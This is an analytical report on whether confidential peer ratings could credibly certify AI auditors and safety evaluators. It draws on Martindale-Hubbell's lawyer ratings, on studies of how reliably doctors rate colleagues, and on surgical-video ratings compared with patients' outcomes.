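# Can Confidential Peer Review Credibly Certify AI Auditors and Safety Evaluators?

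## Confidential peer ratings and what they would have to certify

A peer rating is a judgement of a professional's ability or conduct by others in the same field. Lawyers and doctors have long relied on such ratings because a client or patient can rarely tell good work from bad, while a colleague sometimes can. Raters usually answer in confidence so they can be frank about people they will meet again. A US directory of lawyers has published peer ratings since 1887.

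AI evaluation is a newer occupation with the same problem. AI evaluators are people or organisations outside an AI developer that test its systems or audit its safety practices. Laws, company pledges and open letters increasingly call for them, mostly without specifying how to tell which evaluators are competent and honest.

Someone who reads that an evaluator tested a new model and found no serious danger sees very little of the work behind that conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more about AI systems will not create trust by itself, since many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It calls for independent auditors to examine those details on everyone else's behalf. But readers cannot judge the auditors' work either, because it also involves confidential details and takes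 expertise to interpret.

The terms of the work make this worse, because developers typically grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Readers of a clean report may therefore be unable to tell whether the evaluator was skilled or examined only what the developer chose. Brundage and colleagues ask for an accreditation programme, standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so the concern comes from within the field.

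Officials have reached a similar view of the wider market, which includes much humbler work than testing the most advanced models. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the number of companies selling AI assurance in Britain at more than 524 and called the quality of what they sell "currently unclear". Certificates for such work exist, but buyers can hardly tell what they are worth, and none comes from a body that UKAS, the national accreditation service, has accredited. (Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an organisation is fit to audit, test or certify. Professional registration does something similar for one person, whose skills and experience an assessor compares with a standard.)

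The only reason to have peers assess a candidate is that, in a young field, the people best able to do it are mostly other evaluators. The objection is that they are also the candidate's competitors, former colleagues and friends.

### What a rating can get right or wrong

Competence is the ability to do the work to the required standard. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can break into computer networks shows competence by giving it the tools a real attacker would give it. Integrity is reporting what one found, and disclosing conflicts of interest, even when doing so is against one's interests. The same evaluator shows integrity by publicly reporting a bad result even though the developer's next contract would have paid her salary. An evaluator can have one quality without the other, so a clean report may come from an honest evaluator who ran a weak test or a skilled one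 who hid a bad result.

A rating's reliability is how far it would stay the same if other qualified raters had given it. If five colleagues rate an evaluator 4.5 out of 5 and another five rate her 3, reliability is low. A rating's validity is how well it tracks what it should measure. Competence ratings are valid if, for example, the results of highly rated evaluators hold up more often than those of lower-rated ones when someone repeats the tests. Raters can agree and still be wrong, as when they all admire a fluent conference speaker whose tests none of them has examined.

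Leniency means rating people higher than the rater privately thinks they deserve. For example, a rater might think a colleague deserves a 3 but give a 5 because she will want a favour next year. Even if all raters are equally lenient, a scale with a maximum score can hide differences between the people rated. Suppose three evaluators deserve 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and every rater adds a point where possible. The scores become 4, 5 and 5, so the top two evaluators can no longer be told apart. If some raters add two points and others add none, a weaker evaluator can end up ranked above a stronger one.

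Confidential ratings differ from anonymous ones, though the terms are often used interchangeably. In a confidential rating, the organiser knows who gave which rating, but the rated person and the public do not. In an anonymous rating, not even the organiser knows. The organiser of a confidential scheme can therefore check that raters are qualified, discard ratings from the rated person's business partners, notice when two people keep giving each other top marks, and ask raters follow-up questions. An anonymous scheme allows none of these checks, but its raters don't have to trust the organiser or worry about a leak or a court order.

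The evidence behind a rating matters at least as much. A reputation rating draws on what the rater already knows or has heard about a person, while a work review draws on a sample of actual work, such as a case file, a video of an operation or an audit file. Reputation ratings are quick to collect and can reflect years of conduct, but ten raters may all be repeating one rumour, which makes their agreement about as informative as one opinion. A work review takes hours of expert time and covers only what is in the sample. Studies of the two kinds have produced sharply different results, and a finding about surgeons who watch each other operate is not evidence for a reputation questionnaire.

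### How Martindale-Hubbell rates lawyers

Martindale-Hubbell, the US lawyers' directory, rates lawyers by reputation. Martindale-Avvo now operates the rating system, which is still in use, and its *New AV Preeminent Peer Rated Attorneys* (2026) lists the lawyers who newly reached the top grade in May. This report relies on the company only for a description of its procedure, because its marketing is not evidence that the grades mean anything. Outside studies would have to show whether the grades predict a lawyer's results.

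Either a lawyer or Martindale-Hubbell can start a review. The lawyer needs three years at the bar and a profile in the directory, though not a paid subscription. Martindale-Hubbell takes a list of references from the lawyer, who may name practising lawyers and, in most states, sitting judges, and it adds reviewers of its own choosing from the same area and field of practice. It is unclear how many names the lawyer must supply. An undated guide, Martindale-Avvo's *3 Steps to Getting a Martindale-Hubbell Peer Rating*, sets a minimum of 18 and advises the lawyer to tell them the survey is coming, since lawyers who do so are much more likely to get a rating. Elsewhere the company tells lawyers to submit as many or as few as they choose. Its published rules set no ratio between the lawyer's picks and its own, but Martindale-Hubbell's *About Peer Rating* says that a grade requires enough reviews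 from lawyers with no affiliation to the person under review.

Each reviewer gets an online survey that asks about the lawyer's ethical standards. Peers must confirm those standards before the company will give any award, so high marks for ability cannot make up for a reputation for dishonesty. This rule is sensible, but a reviewer who has never seen the lawyer tempted to act unethically has little evidence for judging those standards.

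The reviewer then gives scores from 1 to 5 for legal knowledge, analytical capabilities, judgment, communication ability and legal experience. Martindale-Hubbell's older *AV Preeminent Ratings Explained* defines these briefly. Analytical capability, for example, means creativity in analysing legal issues and applying technical knowledge. Reviewers can add a written comment, but they do not receive a brief, a contract or a case file to read.

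The company waits two weeks after sending the surveys, then checks the count every day. Once the lawyer has enough "qualified responses", the company closes the review and announces the result, but it doesn't disclose how many are enough. An outsider cannot tell whether a grade is based on a handful of answers or dozens, or how many recipients did not respond. Closing the count at a threshold also gives more weight to quick responders, who probably include friends who knew the survey was coming. The company may let a lawyer who falls short submit more names.

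The highest of the three grades, AV Preeminent, is for lawyers whom many peers place at the top for legal knowledge, communication and ethics. Distinguished is for widely respected lawyers with some experience, and Notable is for lawyers with strong ethical standards. Lawyers with some reviews but too few for a grade are listed as "Peer Reviewed".

Martindale-Hubbell says that about 10 percent of all attorneys hold its top grade. This figure does not show how hard the grade is to get, because it is a share of all attorneys, including the many who have never been rated. If only a fifth of attorneys had been rated, half of those rated would hold the top grade.

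The company describes its reviews as anonymous, but by the definitions above they are confidential, since it verifies each reviewer against its database. Martindale-Hubbell's guidance page, *Attorneys*, promises to keep names separate from responses and to pool the responses before publishing them, but concedes that a rated lawyer may still work out who wrote what. Individual reviews go online within a day of submission, and one firm's profile shows a score of 4.6 from "a Sole Practitioner", with the date and the field, estate planning. A lawyer who has just written to twenty references may be able to identify the reviewer from these details.

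Rated lawyers cannot delete individual reviews, but they can hide all of them from the public, and visitors then see a notice that the lawyer has done so. Rated lawyers must also be willing to rate others. This maintains the supply of raters, but it also means that a lawyer who rates others may later be a candidate for a rating.

Older descriptions of the system still circulate but do not match the present rules. In 2004 the MCCA, an association concerned with minority lawyers in corporate practice, published an account by R. Michael Gibeault, then the company's vice president for ratings. A follow-up in the association's magazine, Diversity & the Bar, added interviews with Gibeault and a senior member of the ratings staff.

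| | 2004 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a review | Mostly the company; about 20 percent came from the lawyer or someone close | The lawyer or the company |
| Who picks the raters | The company, by area and field; the lawyer's references only as a supplement | The lawyer, with additions by the company |
| Usual first review | 10 years after admission in large cities, 5 in smaller ones | Any time after 3 years |
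| Other checks | At most two evaluations from one firm; some interviews by staff | A grade needs enough reviews from unaffiliated lawyers |
| What the public sees | The grade | The grade, individual scores and comments |
| Advertising to the general public | Against the company's rules | Part of the company's sales pitch |

The change in who picks the raters is the most likely to affect accuracy, because people who choose their own referees choose friendly ones. The reviewers the company adds may correct for that, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing the response rates and the ratio of company-picked to self-picked reviewers.

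### Who pays for the rating

In 2004 lawyers used the grades when referring cases to other towns, and the company forbade their use on billboards, on television or in the Yellow Pages. It now tells lawyers that reviews are a marketing necessity and will put stars next to their names in Google's results. Martindale-Avvo sells a premium profile, *ProVantage*, whose sales page offers buyers a way to gather peer endorsements and "work towards achieving an AV Preeminent® Rating". The firm also sells lawyers advertising, websites, live chat and leads to new clients. As early as 2007, the company asked a lawyer for $50 a year to keep an existing rating on display, according to a notice reproduced in LexBlog's *Martindale-Hubbell continues slide*.

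Martindale-Hubbell denies that money affects the grade. It says it never promises a rating to sell a subscription, does not favor subscribers and does not pay reviewers. None of the evidence above contradicts that. Still, the company grades its own customers, so it has little to gain from giving many low marks.

New Jersey regulators have worried about this for years, though more about rival lists than about Martindale-Hubbell. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *In re Opinion 39 of the Committee on Attorney Advertising* (2008) set aside a blanket ban on advertising such honours. The retired judge who prepared the record observed that a lawyer's place on a peer-review list is a fact, but that it rests mainly on "subjective opinions of competence". He suggested twelve conditions for allowing the advertisements. One would bar anyone from issuing a rating for a fee or tying it to a purchase. Another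 would have lawyers who advertise a peer-survey rating disclose how many ballots were sent out and what share came back. A secret threshold is hard to reconcile with this disclosure condition.

Thirteen years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court Committee on Attorney Advertising's *Notice to the Bar* (2021) reminded lawyers that an award needs a real inquiry into the individual's fitness, more rigorous than a survey. It called awards suspect when money changes hands or when lawyers raise their standing by trading endorsements. The notice used AV Preeminent to illustrate the wording an advertisement must carry, which does not establish that the grade is accurate.

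### What a certificate for AI evaluators must do

More would depend on a certificate for AI evaluators than on a badge on a law firm's website, since a government or the public might rely on it when deciding whether to trust a powerful system. It would have to separate good evaluators from bad ones. Martindale-Hubbell hardly attempts this at the lower end. Gibeault wrote that all three ability grades of the time counted as above average, and the company did not hold the lack of a grade against anyone, so clients could not use the ratings to identify poor lawyers. Anyone hiring an AI evaluator needs to be able to identify the poor ones, so a useful certification scheme has to reject some applicants, and certified evaluators have to do measurably better work than uncertified ones. One way to test whether they do is a back-check, an independent repeat of part of an auditor's work to see whether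 the reported result holds.

A certificate must catch dishonesty as well as weak work. In law, state bars have the power to investigate, and the rating company removes a lawyer's grade when a bar reports a suspension or disbarment. AI evaluators have no such disciplinary body, so someone would have to create one before a certificate could rely on its findings. Peers may also struggle to detect dishonesty themselves. The published method often reveals a weak test, but if an evaluator dropped a finding at the developer's request, the evidence would be in private drafts and emails. Colleagues who knew only the published report would go on rating its author as honest.

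Finally, the certificate must stay accurate once money depends on it. Colleagues may be candid in a survey that decides nothing, but when their ratings determine who wins contracts, they can use a high score as a favour or a low one to hurt a rival. People who expect to rate each other again also have a reason to collude by agreeing, openly or tacitly, to exchange good ratings or withhold bad ones. Developers would add to the pressure if they could choose among certified evaluators and preferred lenient ones. A trial with nothing at stake could show that evaluators are able to recognise good work, but not that they would keep reporting it truthfully when their own income or a competitor's depended on the ratings.

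## Measurement studies of doctors rating colleagues

A certificate can separate good evaluators from bad ones only if the raters broadly agree on which is which. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied whether doctors agree about one another. In a typical study, each doctor names some colleagues, who score her from memory on a form with ten to thirty questions. The researchers estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the doctors being rated and how much from who filled in the form, and use this to estimate how many raters a reliable score needs. They also look at which questions get similar answers, because a form with eleven questions may measure only one or two things.

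### Ramsey's studies of American internists

The most influential rating form came from Paul Ramsey's group, which developed it for the American Board of Internal Medicine. The board's written exams could not test qualities such as compassion and integrity, and the group wanted to know whether colleagues could judge them. Two papers from 1989 led up to the form. One tested whether board certification predicts a doctor's later performance, and the other examined how professional associates rate each other's competence. The main study followed in 1993. *Peer assessment of competence* (Norcini, 2003) reports the group's estimate that a doctor needs ratings from 11 colleagues for a reliability of 0.70.

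In 1996 Ramsey and colleagues published a larger trial at eleven US hospitals. Medical directors helped recruit up to 40 board-certified internists at each hospital, and the internists nominated the colleagues who would rate them. The raters scored each internist from 1 to 9 in 11 categories. They returned 3,005 of 4,139 forms (73 percent) after one mailing and no reminder, which is a high rate for busy people with nothing to gain. Of the 228 doctors rated, 187 received at least ten usable forms. Ramsey and colleagues estimated that a reliability of 0.70 requires 10 to 11 raters, close to the earlier estimate.

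Ramsey and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Two factors accounted for nearly 90 percent of the variance, one covering knowledge and clinical management and the other covering humanistic qualities such as compassion. Sixteen doctors, 9 percent of the total, averaged below 7 for overall clinical skill, and they also scored below the rest in every other category, including integrity. They may have been worse in every category, or colleagues who had a low opinion of their clinical skill may have rated them lower on everything else too.

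### How many raters a score needs

The number of raters follows from a formula that psychologists worked out a century ago. Suppose that single ratings vary for two reasons: colleagues see real differences between doctors, and each rater has quirks. Let r be the share of the variation that comes from the doctors. Averaging n ratings leaves that share at r but shrinks the quirks from 1 − r to (1 − r)/n, provided that the raters' quirks are independent. The reliability of the average, R, is the doctors' share of what remains, r / (r + (1 − r)/n). Multiplying top and bottom by n gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

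R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With 11 raters and R = 0.70, this becomes 0.70 × (1 + 10r) = 11r, so 0.70 = 4r and r = 0.175. More than four-fifths of the variation in single ratings therefore comes from something other than the doctor being rated. Reliability is only 0.51 with five such raters and 0.82 with 22.

With a reliability of 0.70, ratings from eleven colleagues can identify a doctor who is far below the rest, but they can't rank the doctors in the middle. *Using a 'peer assessment questionnaire' in primary medical care* (Elwyn, Lewis and colleagues, 2005) reprints results from one of Ramsey's American studies, in which doctors averaged 7.71 for clinical skills with a standard deviation of 0.53. At that reliability, the margin of error on one doctor's score is about plus or minus 0.57. The true score of a doctor rated exactly average might therefore be anywhere from 7.1 to 8.3, a range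 that includes about 70 percent of the doctors in the study if the scores follow a bell curve.

Canadian regulators were the first to make the method a routine part of supervision on a large scale. *Assessment of physician performance in Alberta* (Hall, Violato and colleagues, 1999) describes the Physician Achievement Review, which the province's licensing body made compulsory for every doctor once every five years. Eight medical colleagues, six co-workers such as nurses, and 25 patients each fill in a form about the doctor. The results go to the doctor and a committee, and the programme's principles forbid using them for advertising, which is the main use of Martindale-Hubbell's grades. In an early test with 28 volunteers, reliability was 0.64 with four peers and 0.82 with ten. Both figures fit a single-rater reliability (r) of about 0.31, so six peers would be enough to reach 0.70.

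Later Canadian work also produced fairly high figures. Violato, Lockyer and Fidler (2003), in *Multisource feedback*, applied the method to surgeons, and other researchers cite that study as requiring eight peers. A 2013 review, *Multisource feedback to assess pediatric practice*, lists a 2004 study by Lockyer and a colleague that obtained a figure of 0.83 with an average of 7.6 raters per doctor.

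The largest survey had less encouraging results. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, commissioned it before introducing periodic checks on whether doctors remain fit to practise. Campbell, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *GMC Multi-Source Feedback Study*, collected 17,012 colleague forms on more than a thousand doctors at eleven sites in England and Wales. Their earlier work had set a target of eight colleagues per doctor, but here they needed 15 for reliability to pass 0.70. They attributed the increase to untrained raters, everyday conditions and a more conservative calculation.

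*Evaluation of physicians' professional performance* (Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues, 2012) makes the most optimistic claim. It studied 146 hospital doctors in the Netherlands and concluded that five peers are enough. But its own figures put the variance between doctors at 0.06 and the residual variance at 0.42, so r is 0.06/0.48, or 0.125, and a reliability of 0.70 takes 17 peers. The figure of five seems to come from scaling down Cronbach's alpha in proportion to the number of raters. Alpha measures how closely answers to different questions on a form correlate, so it can be very high even when two colleagues completely disagree about a doctor.

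| Study | Doctors | Peers for 0.70 | Reliability of one peer (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and colleagues | 187 US internists | 10–11 | 0.18–0.19 |
| Hall and colleagues, early test | 28 Alberta volunteers | 6 (calculated) | 0.31 |
| Campbell and colleagues | 1,057 doctors in England and Wales | 15 | 0.13 |
| Overeem and colleagues | 146 Dutch hospital doctors | 5 (as published); 17 (from their variances) | 0.13 |

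Part of the spread comes from the doctors being rated. If the people rated are about equally good, even careful raters will produce a low r, because there is little real difference to find. A figure from one profession therefore doesn't transfer directly to another. AI evaluators may vary more in skill than licensed doctors do, which would raise r. But an evaluator may not have 15 colleagues outside her own organisation who know her work first-hand.

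### What the scores capture

Nearly all doctors score well. On the Alberta form, raters compared the doctor with other physicians they knew, with 3 meaning average, yet the mean on every questionnaire was above 3.5. In the GMC survey, fewer than 1 percent of colleagues' answers were less than satisfactory, and the top quarter of doctors scored only slightly higher than the bottom quarter. More recently, *Are there differences between SIMG surgeons and locally trained surgeons* (2022) reports an average colleague score of 92 percent for 121 surgeons in Australia and New Zealand, and almost a third of the colleagues gave full marks on every question they answered.

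Selection must explain some of the high scores. Only 43 percent of the doctors whom Campbell and colleagues approached agreed to take part, and doctors who expect bad reviews have good reason to decline. But lenient rating would also produce high scores, and Norcini concedes that the data are not enough to separate the two effects. He suspects that scores rise further when the ratings have consequences, which the experiments on honest rating address more directly.

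The two factors in Ramsey's data also have two possible explanations. Good clinicians may tend to be good at all clinical tasks, so a finer breakdown would add little. Or raters may form one general impression and let it influence every answer, which is called a halo effect. Norcini favours neither explanation outright, but he notes that supervisors routinely grade trainee doctors on taking a history or examining a patient although they seldom watch them do it. Overeem and colleagues found six factors in their Dutch data and took this as evidence against a halo effect. However, the largest factor explained 42 percent of the variance and the next only 8 percent, which looks a lot like one dominant impression with some additional detail.

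Integrity matters most for certifying AI auditors and safety evaluators, and the results for it are the least reassuring. It got the highest average score of any category in Ramsey's 1996 study, and again when Elwyn and colleagues tried a version of the form on 113 general practitioners in Wales. Only 2 percent of the Welsh raters felt unable to judge a doctor's integrity, compared with 8 percent for clinical skills and 11 percent for handling complex problems. The raters are very unlikely to have had better evidence about integrity, since colleagues who rarely watch a general practitioner treat patients will see her honesty tested even more rarely. Most raters probably meant that they knew of nothing against the doctor.

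Campbell and colleagues asked some raters to fill in the same form twice, about two weeks apart. Overall scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.85. Correlations for individual questions ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 on clinical, organisational and communication skills, and from 0.45 to 0.60 on honesty, confidentiality and health. Part of this gap may be statistical, since correlations drop when almost everyone gives the top answer. Even so, a certification body that used this form would be judging honesty by its least stable questions.

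### Who picks the raters

Ramsey's group found little sign that doctors who pick their own raters get higher scores. In the 1993 study, they collected ratings from colleagues on two lists, one written by the doctor and one by the doctor's chief of service. Norcini reports no significant difference between the two groups of raters in the scores they gave or in their social and professional ties to the doctor. Hall and colleagues cited a similar earlier finding when they let Alberta's doctors pick their own raters, and the GMC and Dutch researchers also relied on doctors' nominations.

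Archer and McAvoy (2011), in *Factors that might undermine the validity of patient and multi-source feedback*, got a different answer by studying doctors in potential difficulty, whom other bodies had referred to Britain's National Clinical Assessment Service. Both the doctor and the referring body named raters. When all ratings were counted, 28 percent of the doctors scored below satisfactory, compared with 50 percent when only the referring body's raters were counted. Differences in the raters' recorded characteristics did not explain the gap.

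Both findings could well be right. A doctor whom nearly all her colleagues respect gains little from choosing her raters, because any list would give much the same score. But suppose a doctor has 20 colleagues, of whom 12 would give her an 8 and eight would give her a 5. Her true average is 6.8, but if she names ten of her admirers she gets an 8. The ten also agree perfectly, so the ratings look highly reliable and give no sign of the problem. Ramsey's volunteers probably included few doctors with so many critics, whereas every doctor in Archer and McAvoy's sample had already caused concern. Archer and McAvoy's result deserves more weight because a certification scheme has to work for doctors like those.

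The raters chosen by the referring body were not necessarily the accurate ones. A doctor can choose friends to rate her, but an employer in dispute with her can also choose her critics. It is safer for the organiser to list everyone who has worked with the candidate and draw raters from that list at random.

The raters' jobs also matter. In the GMC survey, managers and health workers without a medical degree gave higher scores than fellow doctors did. About 40 percent of the raters in Wales were employees of the doctor they were rating, which Elwyn and colleagues call "a clear source of possible bias". Familiarity with the doctor has no consistent effect. Colleagues with less frequent contact gave lower scores in the GMC survey, but the few Alberta raters who barely knew the doctor gave slightly higher scores than the rest.

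### When doctors review case records

Doctors disagree a great deal about the quality of colleagues' work, even when they review the work itself and all see the same evidence. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Goldman's 1992 review of studies in which doctors judged the quality of care found an average kappa of 0.31, a figure cited in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (2019). In the 2019 study, peers used a purpose-built manual to check medical experts' reports on people's capacity for work, and their kappa for the overall verdict was 0.39.

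In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 doctors with the same training for the task read the same 319 case reports of patients who had bad outcomes after leaving hospital. They judged whether medical care or the underlying disease was to blame. The median kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.26. One reviewer blamed the care in 7 percent of cases and another in 68 percent. There was no case in which all 30 blamed the care. Neither years in practice nor experience of reviewing explained which reviewers were stricter.

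These figures look worse than those for reputation ratings because reputation scores average the ratings of ten or 15 people. Kappa compares one reviewer with another, so its nearest equivalent is r, and 0.26 is higher than the 0.13 to 0.19 in the American, British and Dutch studies. If kappa is put into the Spearman-Brown formula as a rough stand-in for r, six or seven reviewers per case would reach a reliability of 0.70. That would give a dependable verdict on one case, but Norcini points out that a doctor's performance varies from patient to patient, so judging the doctor takes several cases and many more hours of reviewing.

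Reviewers agree more when the profession knows what good care looks like. In *Profiling Quality of Care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004), reviewers used a structured form to assess patients' records. Real differences in quality were much larger relative to noise for high blood pressure and diabetes, where the evidence about treatment was strong. Reviewers' personal standards influenced scores more for chronic lung disease and acute illness, where the evidence was thinner. AI evaluation has few settled standards for a good test, so its reviewers' personal standards would probably also have more influence at first.

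Reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when they know it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney showed this in 1991 with 112 anaesthetists and 21 cases, each in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate care" verdicts by 31 percentage points. Forster's reviewers knew in every case that the patient had done badly, so some may have blamed the care for that reason alone. Anyone who reviews an AI evaluator's tests after the model has caused harm will be tempted to do the same, and hiding the outcome from reviewers is a simple precaution where possible.

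### Agreement without accuracy

The Spearman-Brown formula treats whatever the raters share as information about the doctor. If a surgeon's colleagues all overrate her because she is charming, both their shared error and their real knowledge contribute to r, and adding raters raises the calculated reliability without removing the error. When r is 0.175, a hundred raters reach a reliability of 0.95 whether or not their ratings are accurate.

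Forster and colleagues had no independent record of which patients the care had harmed, so they inferred it from the pattern of votes. By their model, if 14 of 30 reviewers blame the care, the probability that it was at fault is above 99 percent, even though most of the reviewers disagree. That holds only if reviewers make their mistakes independently, and doctors who trained on the same textbooks may well make the same mistakes.

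Testing whether scores are accurate requires comparing them with something else. In *Review of instruments for peer assessment of physicians*, Evans, Elwyn and Edwards (2004) searched 4,566 articles and found three forms with any published statistical testing, including Ramsey's and Alberta's. None had been properly checked against an outside measure or against groups of doctors already known to differ. Evans and colleagues also thought the usual reliability target was too low, since a standard textbook treats 0.75 as the minimum for a useful instrument, but they considered it premature to argue about reliability while validity was in doubt. They were especially doubtful about ratings of integrity and compassion, and asked how many colleagues are in a position to judge these qualities.

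Some later checks are nearly circular. Campbell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the GMC form and another questionnaire, but the same colleagues had filled in both. In *Peer Assessment of Professional Performance by Hospitalist Physicians*, Bhogal, Howell and colleagues had 22 doctors at one hospital rate each other and name three colleagues they would choose to treat a loved one. The chosen doctors also had high ratings, which the researchers count as evidence of validity. The match shows that the doctors rated sincerely, but they could all have been mistaken about who was good.

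Better evidence exists, but it is limited. Ramsey's group found that doctors who had scored higher on the board's certifying exam tended to get higher ratings from colleagues, so the ratings reflect medical knowledge to some extent. Comparing ratings with patients' results, such as surgical complications, is a stricter test and needs a different kind of study. Patients' opinions are a poor substitute for those results. In the GMC survey, 18 doctors had unusually low overall scores only from colleagues, 14 only from patients, and one from both.

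Wright, Richards and colleagues (2012) analysed the same survey in *Multisource Feedback in Evaluating the Performance of Doctors*, and advise against using such ratings alone to decide whether a doctor is fit to practise. Archer and McAvoy's results show why a regulator might agree. The referred doctors in their sample scored lower than an ordinary comparison group, so colleagues had noticed something, or had at least heard about the referral. A referral does not prove that a doctor is bad, but with all raters counted, 72 percent of these doctors were rated satisfactory or better.

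## Outcome studies of highly rated doctors

Surgery is a good field for checking doctors' ratings against patients' results. Hospitals record complications and deaths, statisticians can adjust for how sick the patients were, and keyhole operations produce video that colleagues can score without knowing who operated. Researchers have used these records to test both work reviews, based on videos of operations, and reputation ratings, based on surveys that ask physicians to name the best doctors.

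### Scoring videos of operations

The best-known study is *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, which John Birkmeyer and colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013. Twenty Michigan surgeons who treat obesity each sent in one video of a keyhole gastric bypass, which reduces the stomach to a small pouch and reroutes the gut. They chose the videos themselves and were supposed to pick a typical case. At least ten surgeons from the same statewide programme scored each video from 1 to 5 on skills such as gentleness, instrument handling and flow of the operation, without knowing who had operated. The average scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.8, a much wider spread than reputation questionnaires usually produce.

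Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the records of 10,343 bypass patients, adjusting for differences in the patients' health. Surgeons in the bottom quarter for skill had complications in 14.5 percent of patients, compared with 5.2 percent for the top quarter. Patients of the bottom quarter also needed another operation about twice as often (3.4 percent compared with 1.6 percent) and died more often (0.26 percent compared with 0.05 percent).

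The difference in deaths is much less certain than the difference in complications. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* reports caseloads of 53 bypasses a year for low-skill surgeons and 157 for high-skill surgeons. If the five surgeons in each group maintained those caseloads for the six years of the study, the death rates amount to about four deaths among the low-skill surgeons' patients and two among the high-skill surgeons' patients.

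Those caseloads also suggest that the top surgeons may have been better simply because they had more practice. The reason hardly matters to a certifier, since reviewers could identify them from the videos either way. But counting operations takes far less work than watching videos, so a certifier would need to know whether the videos reveal more, and twenty surgeons are too few to settle that.

According to a letter in reply, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), bypass technique is fairly standard and the finding might not hold for other kinds of surgery. Later studies partly support this.

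In *Video ratings of surgical skill and late outcomes of bariatric surgery*, Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) followed 3,631 bypass patients of the 20 Michigan surgeons for a year. Patients of the best- and worst-rated surgeons had lost about the same amount of weight, and similar shares had recovered from high blood pressure or sleep apnoea. Diabetes went away slightly more often among patients of the worst-rated surgeons (78.8 against 72.8 percent), but this may be chance, since the researchers compared many outcomes. A video shows how cleanly a surgeon cuts and sews, which probably has little effect on a patient's weight a year later.

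Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) found in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* that the same 20 surgeons' bypass scores did not predict their results in sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation that removes part of the stomach without rerouting the gut. The top-rated surgeons were faster and did more than twice as many obesity operations a year as the lowest-rated surgeons, but their sleeve patients had just as many complications.

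The scores might have failed because they came from the wrong operation, so *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) used peer scores of sleeve videos from 25 surgeons. These scores were not associated with the overall complication rate either, but they were associated with the problems that surgical technique is most likely to cause. Patients of top-rated surgeons had fewer blockages, less bleeding and about a quarter as many repeat operations. All of these were rare, and the top-rated surgeons again had more practice, with about three times as many sleeve operations a year.

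The closest replication of the original result comes from colon surgery. In Illinois, 17 surgeons from 11 hospitals each submitted a video of an operation to remove the right side of the colon. At least ten randomly assigned peers and two experts scored each video, after watching a sample that showed what different scores should look like. The researchers also grouped together complications that a surgeon's technique was unlikely to affect. If higher-rated surgeons merely had healthier patients, the scores should have tracked these complications too, but they explained about 3 percent of the variation in this group, compared with 26 percent for complications overall.

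| Study | Surgeons | Video | Result compared | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birkmeyer and colleagues | 20 | Bypass | Complications after bypass | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Scally and colleagues | Same 20 | Bypass | Excess weight lost after a year | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| Varban and colleagues, 2016 | Same 20 | Bypass | Complications after sleeve | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Varban and colleagues, 2019 | 25 | Sleeve | Repeat operations after sleeve | 0.92% | 0.24% |
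| Illinois study | 17 | Colon | Complications after colon surgery | 20.6% | 15.5% |

The Illinois figures for colon surgery are uncertain because the four surgeons in the bottom group performed only 26 of the 1,120 operations. Their complication rate therefore comes largely from a statistical model that draws on other surgeons' records. Across all types of operation, the bottom group had 505 cases, and the gap in complication rates remained, at 9.4 against 6.9 percent. This suggests that skill in one operation carries over to others, contrary to the Michigan result for sleeve gastrectomy. The ratings may also be related to survival. *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) reports that Brajcich and colleagues found that colon cancer patients lived longer if their surgeons had higher scores in the same Illinois programme.

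### How well the video result holds up

*Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) searched the literature up to August 2021 and found only seven studies that scored videos of real operations and compared the scores with patients' results. Together the studies covered 151 surgeons and 17,932 operations. In the pooled results, patients of highly rated surgeons had 0.37 times the odds of a bad outcome (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66) and 0.44 times the odds of a repeat operation. Their odds of death, infection and readmission were also lower, but those differences could have been due to chance.

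The pooled figures deserve some caution because the seven studies cover seven different operations and some are very small. One followed a single surgeon through 46 operations, so it can show that his higher-rated operations had better results, but not that raters can tell surgeons apart. Some of the confidence intervals are also implausibly narrow. The interval for bleeding runs from 0.65 to 0.68, apparently because only two studies measured bleeding and their results happened to be nearly the same.

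More than half of the 151 surgeons come from one British study of colon surgery by Mackenzie and colleagues (2015), which is also the closest of the seven to a certification exam. Two raters scored the videos, and surgeons needed an average of at least 2.7 to pass. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* reports that complications followed 8.7 percent of operations in the pass group and 25 percent in the fail group. The study had 85 surgeons, two videos per surgeon and 171 patients, so these complications apparently followed the same operations that the raters scored. A difficult case can make a surgeon look clumsy and also leave the patient worse off, which would produce this pattern even if all the surgeons were equally good. Birkmeyer's design is stronger on this point because it used one video per surgeon to predict results in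 thousands of other patients.

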